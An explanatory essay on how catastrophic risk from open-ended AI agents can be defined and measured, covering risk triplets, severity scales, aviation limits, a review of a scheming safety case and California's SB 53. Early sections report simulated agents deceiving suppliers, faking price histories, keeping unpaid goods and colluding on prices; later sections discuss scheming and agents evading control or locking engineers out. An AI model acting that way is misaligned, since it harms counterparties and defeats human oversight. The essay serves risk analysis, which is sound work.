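# Defining and Quantifying Catastrophic Events from AI Agents When the Possible Harms Cannot Be Listed in Advance

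## Why the harms of an open-ended AI agent cannot be listed in advance

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, sending messages or spending money. It chooses each action based on the result of the last. An open-ended agent chooses its own steps toward the goal, in settings that its developers did not specify in advance. Regulators, insurers and developers want to know how likely such an agent is to cause a catastrophic event, meaning one whose harm exceeds a stated level of severity. Engineers assessing the same risk for a power station normally start by listing the ways it can fail. Nobody can complete such a list for an open-ended agent, and this causes most of the difficulty in defining and measuring its risks.

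*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated test from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent the ordinary task of running a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders from them by email and moves the goods from storage into the machine. The agent is told "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance" and can choose its own method. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

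Three models tested on Vending-Bench in September 2026 each wronged their suppliers in a different way. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy. Agents can also harm rival operators. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which competing agents coordinated prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 ignored customer complaints that should have led to refunds.

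All of that happened in simulation, and none of it comes near a catastrophe. But agents now do similar work in the real world, where they hire staff and manage supply chains (Fortune, 2026), so they can also harm employees. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that an AI shop manager called Luna forgot a policy it had written itself and dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone listing beforehand what could go wrong with a vending business would have thought of spoiled stock and bankruptcy, but probably not fake price histories.

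### Risk as a set of triplets

Most quantitative work on risk goes back to one definition. The risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An answer to all three is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

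Here sᵢ is a scenario, a described chain of events from a starting cause to a harm. Its probability is pᵢ, and xᵢ is the amount of damage it causes.

*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) advises analysts to begin with a clear description of the "as-planned" scenario, s₀. For a vending machine with no AI in it, s₀ is short: the machine keeps the drinks cold, takes the money and releases a can. Each harmful scenario is a departure from s₀. Suppose the owner thinks of three, one of which is a fire. The figures for the fire come from Kaplan's illustration, read here as a yearly risk, and the figures for the other two are invented.

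| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage | Probability of this much damage or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin mechanism jams | 30% | $50 | 32.01% |
| Cooling fails and stock spoils | 2% | $500 | 2.01% |
| Electrical fire | 0.01% | $100,000 | 0.01% |

The last column adds the probabilities from the bottom up, assuming that the scenarios exclude one another. Plotting these sums against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. They objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". By that formula, spoiled stock and fire are equal risks because each costs the owner $10 in an average year, but few owners would treat them as the same.

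Each row is a category. "Electrical fire" covers fires of every size and origin, just as "pipe break" in a reactor study covers every break in every pipe, so a finite list can cover an infinite number of possible events. But the curve sums only the listed rows. If the machine can also topple onto a customer, again with a probability of 0.01% and damage of $100,000, the true chance of a loss that large is twice what the table gives. If the listed probabilities are right, omitting a scenario can only make the calculated risk too low.

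Every probability in such a table also needs an exposure, the amount of use over which it holds. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of fire is tolerable per machine-year but not per sale. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that engineers usually state probabilities per unit of time, such as a year, while Kaplan and Garrick also counted occurrences per trial. The choice matters a great deal for software because its use can grow fast. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in n tasks is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, or about 63% after a million tasks. Independence is doubtful, however, because copies of one model share the same faults.

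The number of harmful failures depends on what people use a model for as well as how much they use it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) weights an older model's refusal rates in a test by how often users make such harmful requests in real conversations. The model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful content, so it failed about twice as often on hateful content. After the weighting, the estimated failure rates were roughly one per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven per 100,000 for hateful content.

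### Where the list comes close to complete

The triplet definition suits a new drug well. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of liver damage. Many drugs strain the liver, so doctors and regulators worry about liver damage with each new one. They already know what it is, how to detect it with a laboratory test or a scan, and what it does to a patient. They lack only the probability of liver damage given the drug and the dose, which clinical trials can estimate by counting cases. Medicine needed more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make such cases countable. On this account, the list of possible side effects exists partly because institutions did this work, so other fields cannot assume they have a similar list.

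The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backward through the combinations of component failures and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and works forward through the safety systems that then succeed or fail. Both methods require analysts to know the system's parts and how they connect. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which describes both methods, concludes that analysts can specify and bound the failures of nuclear and aerospace systems, but not those of the most advanced AI systems.

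An agent differs from a reactor in degree, because the possible accidents at a reactor cannot all be listed either. Critics of the reactor study complained that any list of scenarios is finite while reality is not, and they worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, but replied that every alternative to building reactors has the same gap, so the gap alone is no basis for choosing between them. They proposed adding a row for "everything else", now often called a residual category. The difference between agents and reactors is still large, and it has several sources.

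### What changes when the machine chooses its own steps

Kaplan's advice to begin with s₀ is impossible to follow when an agent runs the vending machine. The owner can describe the result they want, which is more money in the account, but not the steps, because the agent chooses them as it goes. Even with only two options at each of 3,000 messages, there are more than 10⁹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

An agent's harms are hard to list because no one knows everything the agent could affect, rather than because there are so many possible harms. A pipe can also break in infinitely many ways, but an engineer can sort the breaks into a few categories by knowing what the pipe carries and what stands next to it. An agent with an email account and a bank card can reach anyone who reads email or takes payment, and no engineering drawing shows everyone and everything it could affect.

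In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the agents choose which business to run. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business received $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a payment system, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start further agents. The companies included Same Day Funeral Programs and Translated by Tomorrow. A misprinted funeral programme and a mistranslated document are very different failures, and an analyst would have had no reason to consider either before the agents chose their businesses. All 15 businesses lost money, which suggests that these agents were not yet good at the task, but this does not reduce the number of possible harms.

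*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes two general limits on safety testing. The first, "unanticipated behaviours", is that developers cannot fully foresee before release how a model will act in a complex environment, because users find new applications and new ways of prompting it, and because it may operate among other agents. For example, a test of one agent alone could never have produced the price coordination between vending agents. The second is that a model's abilities can stay hidden for a while. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out intermediate reasoning steps.

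The other limit, "unknown threat models", concerns the routes to disaster. Shevlane and colleagues consider it difficult to anticipate all the plausible ones, especially for highly capable models, which "could find creative strategies for achieving their goals". Unlike a reactor, an agent instructed to maximise a bank balance searches for ways to achieve its goal, and a more capable agent will find more strategies that no analyst considered. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues go further and say that anticipating all such routes is impossible. They are surely right, but an estimate of risk depends on how much probability the missing routes carry, and their claim doesn't settle that.

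Evaluators face the same problem. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that they must first know which capabilities to investigate, and that AI systems may have cognitive abilities very unlike those of humans. For instance, a language model trained partly on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. If a system can acquire new abilities by itself, evaluators have no fixed set of capabilities to test.

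An incomplete list of possible harms is not in itself a reason to forbid an activity. Employers cannot list everything a human shop manager might do, yet they still hire managers. But employers can draw on very long experience of how human managers behave, while agents have run real businesses for a couple of years at most. A bad manager also usually damages only one shop, whereas a fault in a widely used model is present wherever the model is used.

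### Known odds, unknown odds and unawareness

"We don't know the risk" can describe three quite different situations.

In the mildest case, people know the probabilities but not the outcome. Kaplan and Garrick imagine a blindfolded person about to draw one coupon from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The chance of drawing number 632 or lower is 0.632, and the only unknown is which coupon will come up.

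In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a worse case, in which people can name the events but cannot attach probabilities to them. An agent that cheats its suppliers is now an example. Simulations have produced this behavior repeatedly, but the rate in a simulation is not a rate per year of real trading.

Unawareness, where the possibility has not occurred to anyone making the assessment, is worse still. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching into the mailbox was risky, he would have said of course not. He had no estimate of the chance of a snake, not even a low or vague one. Carpenter and colleagues call this condition "radical uncertainty" and regard it as the deeper obstacle for AI.

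The distinction between Knight's case and unawareness matters because the usual remedy, assigning probabilities, works only in Knight's case. Kaplan and Garrick treat a probability as a degree of confidence, and they argue that probabilities are needed precisely when data are scarce. An analyst who can name an event can therefore always give a wide range for its probability, even if doing so is uncomfortable. An analyst cannot do this for a scenario they have never thought of, except by grouping all such scenarios together.

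Carpenter and colleagues divide events into the unimagined, the imagined and the observed, and assume that events move only in that direction. Imagination and experience do move events out of the first category, but current safety tests do little to speed this up. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested for familiar risks with triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new instances of risks that researchers already understood, and five covered problems that other fields had documented but safety testers had mostly ignored. Only two addressed entirely unforeseen behaviour.

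### Dividing outcomes without listing causes

A list of possible outcomes can be complete if it classifies them by severity instead of by cause. For example, an agent either causes more than 50 deaths in a year or it does not. These two classes cover every possible year and never overlap, whether the deaths come from contaminated drinks, a hospital's computers or some mechanism that nobody has yet conceived. Users of fault trees already work this way, since they define core damage before they trace its causes. An analyst still has to decide which deaths to attribute to the agent and how long after the event to keep counting, but can make those decisions without foreseeing any particular accident.

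This also answers part of a theoretical worry. Carpenter and colleagues point out that standard probability theory needs events that people can describe and that do not overlap, and they argue that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the set of outcomes is indeterminate. That seems right for a set of causes. But "more than 50 deaths" and "50 deaths or fewer" meet both requirements, so the probability that a given agent causes more than 50 deaths in a year is meaningful even for someone who cannot describe one way it might happen.

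Knowing that quantity is another matter. It is tempting to reason that, with two outcomes and no information, each should get a half. But the same reasoning would also give a half to "more than 100 deaths", and then the chance of a toll between 51 and 100 would have to be zero, which is absurd. The division by itself yields only weak constraints, for example that more than 1,000 deaths cannot be likelier than more than 50. An actual number has to come from evidence, and much of the evidence concerns particular causes. If C stands for "more than 50 deaths in a year", then

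P(C) = P(C through a listed scenario) + P(C through an unlisted scenario)

Causal models and expert judgement can help estimate the first term. If that estimate is right, it sets a minimum for P(C), and each further scenario analysts add can raise that minimum. No list of scenarios can set a maximum, because it contains no information about the size of the second term.

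## Severity classes: deciding how much harm counts as catastrophic

An analyst can sort outcomes by severity without foreseeing their causes, but someone still has to set the boundaries between classes. Proposed cut-offs for AI range from about 50 deaths to several million, and one is set at hundreds of millions of people affected. The same event can therefore count as a catastrophe on one scale and a local accident on another.

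### How a severity scale is built

People who build a severity scale first choose which kinds of harm to count, such as deaths, injuries or lost money, and a unit for each. They then set cut-offs that divide each kind of harm into severity classes. Finally, they decide how the kinds compare, so that users can rank an event with many deaths and small financial losses against one with few deaths and large losses.

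The US Department of Defense made all four decisions in MIL-STD-882E, its safety standard for equipment such as vehicles, aircraft and weapons.

| Class | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
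| Marginal | Injury costing one or more working days | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury costing no working days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

A hazard belongs to the highest class it could reach in any one column. A fault that could kill a mechanic is catastrophic even if the repair costs $200. Under this rule, users don't have to do arithmetic across columns, but one death falls in the same class as a $10 million loss.

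These cut-offs suit an engineer designing a truck, who needs to distinguish a bruise from a lost hand and a lost hand from a death. They are much less useful for an AI agent with millions of users, because the top class covers everything from one death to human extinction.

### Why engineers pair each class with a frequency

Deciding what to do about a hazard requires both its severity class and the probability of the accident over the life of the item, which MIL-STD-882E combines into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard with a probability of one in 500 is a high risk, which only a senior official may accept. It is still a medium risk if the probability is below one in a million, and engineers can lower that rating only by removing the hazard or making its worst outcome less severe.

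Civil aviation regulators divide failures of an aircraft's systems into five classes (no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic) and set an explicit limit on how often each may occur. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. European guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one about once in a billion.

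The pairing turns a description of harm into a design requirement. Once engineers class a failure of the flight controls as catastrophic, the manufacturer must show that it will happen less than once in a billion hours and that no single fault can cause it. If they class it as hazardous, the manufacturer may tolerate it a hundred times as often. The boundary between two classes can therefore determine whether an aircraft needs another backup system.

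The figure of one in a billion came from a short calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and they gave each an equal share of the total:

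10⁻⁷ per flight hour ÷ 100 failures = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each failure

In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, one such failure occurring at its maximum allowed rate would happen about once in 20 years. If all 100 occurred at that rate, they would cause five accidents a year, and 1,000 would cause 50. So limiting the rate of each failure controls the total only if the estimated number of possible failures is roughly right.

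Nobody can supply that number for an open-ended agent. A regulator could still limit the total risk, for instance by tolerating at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year that an agent causes more than 50 deaths. But it could not divide that limit among the listed causes, because the unlisted ones would need a share of unknown size.

Most AI companies have not set a usable limit of either kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It defines a risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on defining one, and the policies often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

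### The cut-offs proposed for AI

OpenAI, one of the companies that give figures for severity, has published two sets that differ widely. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the threshold for "severe harm" at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) presented the lower thresholds in May as part of its compliance with Californian and European rules, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach. The company chose the higher threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

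OpenAI may change the higher threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework* after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. In September, however, OpenAI still judged the model under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*, which linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the April 2025 version.

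A more detailed scale comes from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to take each risk they knew about and divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For deaths and money, the upper three levels are as follows.

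| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale originally set the start of "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but pilot testing showed that some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the figure to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" where it was, so a loss of $50 billion falls into neither level. The "severe" level is also very wide, covering both an accident that kills 150 people and one that kills 900,000.

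Other writers set the threshold even higher. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophic harm, along with severe disruption of the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population (now more than 800 million people) but recovery is possible. They count people affected, who may all survive. They don't apply the threshold strictly. One of their examples is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial system, and only India and China have that many people.

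### One power failure on six scales

Suppose an agent managing an electricity grid makes an error that cuts power to ten million people for a week. Medical equipment stops, homes overheat, and 120 people die. Another 3,000 go to hospital and survive.

We can estimate the cost from the electricity lost. At American rates of use, ten million people would go without about 2 million megawatt-hours. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, values electricity lost in long blackouts at $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour. The loss would therefore be $20 billion to $30 billion, and we use the midpoint, $25 billion.

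| Scale | Cut-off for the class | The power failure |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, "catastrophic" | 1 death or $10 million | Catastrophic |
| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Above the cut-off |
| OpenAI, own policy, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Depends on the injuries |
| Saeri and colleagues, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million deaths or $100 billion | Severe by deaths, no level by cost |
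| Chin, "catastrophic" | Several million deaths, for example | Not catastrophic |
| Grey and Segerie, "catastrophic" | About 10% of humanity affected | Local |

On the military scale, the event is far into the top class, with 120 times the deaths and 2,500 times the loss required. It also exceeds both figures in OpenAI's legal framework. Under the company's own policy, 120 deaths and $25 billion are both too low, so the classification depends on how many of the 3,000 hospital patients were gravely injured. On the Delphi scale, the deaths make the event severe, but its cost falls into the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Grey and Segerie would call it local, and they give a regional power outage as an example of a local risk. Ten million people are about 0.12% of humanity.

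All of these answers are reasonable. A regulator who wants to hear about accidents early needs a low cut-off, and a researcher studying threats to civilisation needs a high one. But a claim such as "this agent has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe" has no definite meaning until its author states how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

### Deaths, injuries and money

Any scale that lists deaths and money side by side implies a rough exchange rate between them, intended or not. Dividing the money cut-off by the deaths cut-off gives $100,000 per death for the Delphi scale, $10 million for MIL-STD-882E, and $20 million for OpenAI's legal framework. OpenAI's own policy gives $100 million if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion.

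This thousandfold spread affects which events reach the top level. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, so a slightly costlier storm would reach the Delphi study's "catastrophic" level, the same level as a million deaths. I don't read the figure as anyone's view of what a life is worth, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the entries at one level might not be equivalent. Still, anyone who counts catastrophic events this way will be counting costly storms together with mass deaths.

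Injuries raise the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's policy treats a grave injury as equal to a death. The Delphi scale counts casualties at one level and deaths at the next, although "casualties" usually includes the injured. Stix and colleagues mention an alternative for future work, which scores each affected person from 0 to 1 by how badly their health has suffered. If a death counts as 1 and a hospital case as 0.1, the power failure's 120 deaths and 3,000 hospital cases score 420. If a hospital case counts as 0.5, they score 1,620, so the weights would need as much justification as the cut-offs do.

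### Rights, democracy and trust

Some harms have no natural unit. Nobody can measure the loss of a free press in deaths or dollars without first deciding what a free press is worth. Saeri and colleagues included human and civil rights, democratic norms and privacy among their ten kinds of harm, but did not list loss of trust separately. They described each level of harm in words, placing "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" at the top level, alongside more than a million deaths.

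The matching is uncertain, as its authors admit. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and they ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. They adjusted the cut-offs after six experts thought aloud while using the scale, but they think a proper answer would need a separate Delphi study. They also suspect that some participants relied on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

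Converting everything into money would hide these judgements inside a price. It seems better to report a class for each column, so that readers can see that the power failure was severe in deaths but did little damage to democratic norms. When a single class is necessary, the military rule of taking the highest one still works. People can use it without agreeing how many deaths a rigged election is worth, as long as they agree that such an election is bad enough to call for the same response as the other events in its class.

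### Small harms that add up

Cut-offs for a "single incident" miss harm that arrives in small amounts. Stix and colleagues examine a scenario in which an AI email assistant slowly makes its users more anxious and quicker to take offence, and it takes years for everyone to notice. They suppose that the share of American adults with an anxiety disorder rises by one percentage point, which is 2.74 million people. At $2,305 each in extra medical costs, the harm comes to $6.32 billion a year.

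OpenAI's legal cut-off is $1 billion from a single incident, and here no single incident can be identified. The Delphi study asked about harm over five years, and five years of these costs would come to $31.6 billion, which again falls in the gap. Counting only the first year would put the loss in the severe class.

A scale that covers harms accumulating across many incidents has to specify the period over which they are counted and which systems are included. It might include one product, one company's models or every AI system in the world. If it includes enough systems over a long enough period, almost any common nuisance would count as a catastrophe, which is presumably one reason lawmakers and companies prefer to assess single incidents. Assessing single incidents makes reporting easier, but it leaves out the cumulative harm that software used by a billion people can easily cause.

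### Persistence

Persistence is the difficulty of stopping a harm once it has begun, and a count of the damage so far does not measure it. Two power failures can cause the same damage in their first week, but one ends when engineers switch the agent off and restart the grid, while the other continues because the agent has locked the engineers out.

Existing scales only partly account for time. MIL-STD-882E separates reversible from irreversible damage to the environment. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if its severe harms would be "immediately felt" or if no feasible measure could remedy them. Grey and Segerie use the possibility of recovery to separate catastrophic risks from existential ones, which would permanently end or cripple humanity's future.

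Stix and colleagues tried to sort scenarios by both severity and persistence. Severity meant how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence meant how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started, not how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate its cost. These included four human extinctions, two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war. The researchers used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. Disasters that hurt more people, or hurt them more, tend to cost more, and studies of blackouts, heatwaves and recessions suggest that harms that take longer to stop do too. Cost figures were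 also readily available, while the scenarios gave few details about how hard the harm would be to stop.

They sorted the results into three classes. "Deviation" covers harm below $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control exceeds that threshold but can still be contained, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict and none were deviations. One of the bounded scenarios is a blackout, modelled as three months in which 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet. Its estimated cost is $2.26 trillion, about 90 times that of the invented week-long failure.

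The classes are useful, but the graph plots the same cost estimate on both axes. Stix and colleagues used it for both severity and difficulty of stopping the harm, so every scenario lies on one diagonal line and none could be rated severe but easy to stop, or mild but impossible to stop. They acknowledge that the two measures are not always equivalent and invite better methods. An obvious candidate for measuring difficulty could be the time needed to stop the harm, with a separate mark for harms that cannot be stopped.

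Money also distorts severity at the top of the scale. For a pandemic that kills 25% to 35% of humanity, Stix and colleagues value each life at $50,000 and reach a cost of $100 trillion to $140 trillion. They put extinction at $543.5 trillion, less than five years of the world's current economic output. The axes then compress the differences further by using logarithms:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

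The email assistant scores 66 on this formula, the pandemic about 96 and extinction 100, so a reader could easily conclude that the email assistant is two-thirds as bad as extinction.

### A safety claim without a severity level

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind's case addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both an awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both.

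Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case and found no definition of "severe harm" in it (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). In a separate paper, DeepMind had deliberately left the threshold for society to decide, though it excluded harms that happen regularly, such as car crashes, and included human extinction. The reviewers replied that, while society has no agreed answer, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers. That seems right, since a company can name the level it tested against without claiming to settle what society should tolerate.

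The reviewers needed a severity threshold to assess the claim, so they built one from a New York law and a British government scale. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Their appendix instead sets the death threshold at more than 100 with no upper limit, which would include an incident with 5,000 deaths that the 100 to 1,000 range would exclude.

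With a severity level in place, Barrett and colleagues could test one of DeepMind's premises, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this premise that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases ordinary controls failed to stop the error, so the harm required no stealth.

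Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own threshold, since Knight Capital lost less than half a billion dollars. The outage would meet OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars only if its worldwide cost were about 100 times the British figure. The outage therefore refutes the premise at the reviewers' threshold, but neither example refutes it at OpenAI's. The reviewers listed the under-specified claim among the gaps in the safety case and concluded that the argument was not rigorous enough to support a decision to deploy the model.

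## Legal definitions that pair a damage threshold with a list of causes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to explain publicly how they assess "catastrophic risk" and to report certain incidents to the state. The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets numerical thresholds for harm, but it also has other conditions, so an accident can exceed the thresholds many times over and still fall outside the definition.

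### The clauses of California's definition

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a catastrophic risk must meet all of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Foreseeable and material risk" | Someone could anticipate the risk, and it is large enough to matter | Any probability or period |
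| A frontier model | The developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Agents that run on smaller models |
| "Materially contribute" | The model matters to the outcome but need not be the only cause | How large the contribution must be |
| Severity | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Which injuries are serious |
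| "A single incident" | All the harm comes from one incident | Where one incident ends and the next begins |
| Listed conduct | The model does one of three things | How to judge a model's intent |

The three kinds of conduct are:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
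- evading the control of the developer or user.

Unlike the aviation rules, SB 53 gives no probability. A developer who estimates a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster cannot tell from the act whether that is "material", or whether the estimate should cover one task, one year or the model's lifetime.

The word "foreseeable" could exclude harms nobody has thought of, though probably fewer than it seems to. In negligence cases, American courts usually require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the chain of events that led to it. If they read SB 53 the same way, a developer who knew its agent could attack computer networks could not excuse itself by showing that nobody had predicted the particular attack.

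"Materially contribute" covers cases where a person does most of the harm. A terrorist who makes a pathogen with a model's advice is the main cause of the deaths, but the advice can still be a material contribution. The act excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, as well as lawful activity by the federal government.

All of this defines a risk, which a developer has to assess before anything has happened. For events that have already happened, SB 53 has a separate term, "critical safety incident", with four kinds:

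- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a loss of control of the model causes death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

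Developers must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### How the list narrows the threshold

On its own, the severity condition would cover any harm, including deaths from causes that nobody has yet imagined. The list of conduct then removes part of what the threshold let in. If C stands for an incident above the threshold,

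P(C) = P(C through listed conduct) + P(C through any other conduct)

and SB 53 covers only the first term. A risk analyst leaves scenarios out because no one has thought of them. SB 53 leaves out the second term even when everyone can describe the accident in detail.

The list is still more flexible than a list of scenarios, because "evading control" specifies no victim, weapon or kind of harm. If an agent escapes its developer's control and then kills 60 people by a method nobody foresaw, the event qualifies. The definition misses unimagined harms mainly when they come from an agent doing its assigned work.

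In its findings, the legislature names AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as its main concerns, and the definition's list of causes follows them closely. Lawmakers presumably didn't want AI developers to report every large trading loss or industrial accident, which other laws already cover. That aim is sensible for a reporting law, but the resulting definition is a poor measure of how much harm AI agents could do.

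The list will also be slow to change. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk".

### Four test cases

Suppose an agent evades its developer's control and shuts down a hospital's computers, and 40 patients die. SB 53 lists this conduct, but its severity threshold is more than 50 deaths and serious injuries combined, so the harm falls short. Eleven serious injuries in the same incident would bring the total over the threshold. The developer must report the event either way, because one death is enough when the cause is a loss of control. The 40 deaths also do not show that the risk was below the threshold. If the same failure could just as easily have struck a larger hospital, the developer may have faced a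 foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

**Ten thousand small thefts.** Suppose 10,000 copies of one purchasing agent, working without oversight, each cheat a supplier out of $500. Theft by false pretense is on the list of causes. The total is $5 million, or 0.5% of the $1 billion threshold, so the severity clause again decides the case, even if all the thefts are added together. Three million such thefts would total $1.5 billion, and whether they met the definition would depend on the meaning of "a single incident". The developer could argue that there were three million incidents, and the state could argue that one faulty update caused a single large one. SB 53 does not define "incident". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law also has no rule for adding incidents together.

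An investment fund's trading agent could follow its instructions, place only legal orders and still lose $3 billion in an afternoon. SB 53 counts "intangible property" as property, so the loss would probably pass the law's damage threshold. But none of the law's listed causes would apply, because the agent built no weapon, committed no crime and did not evade anyone's control.

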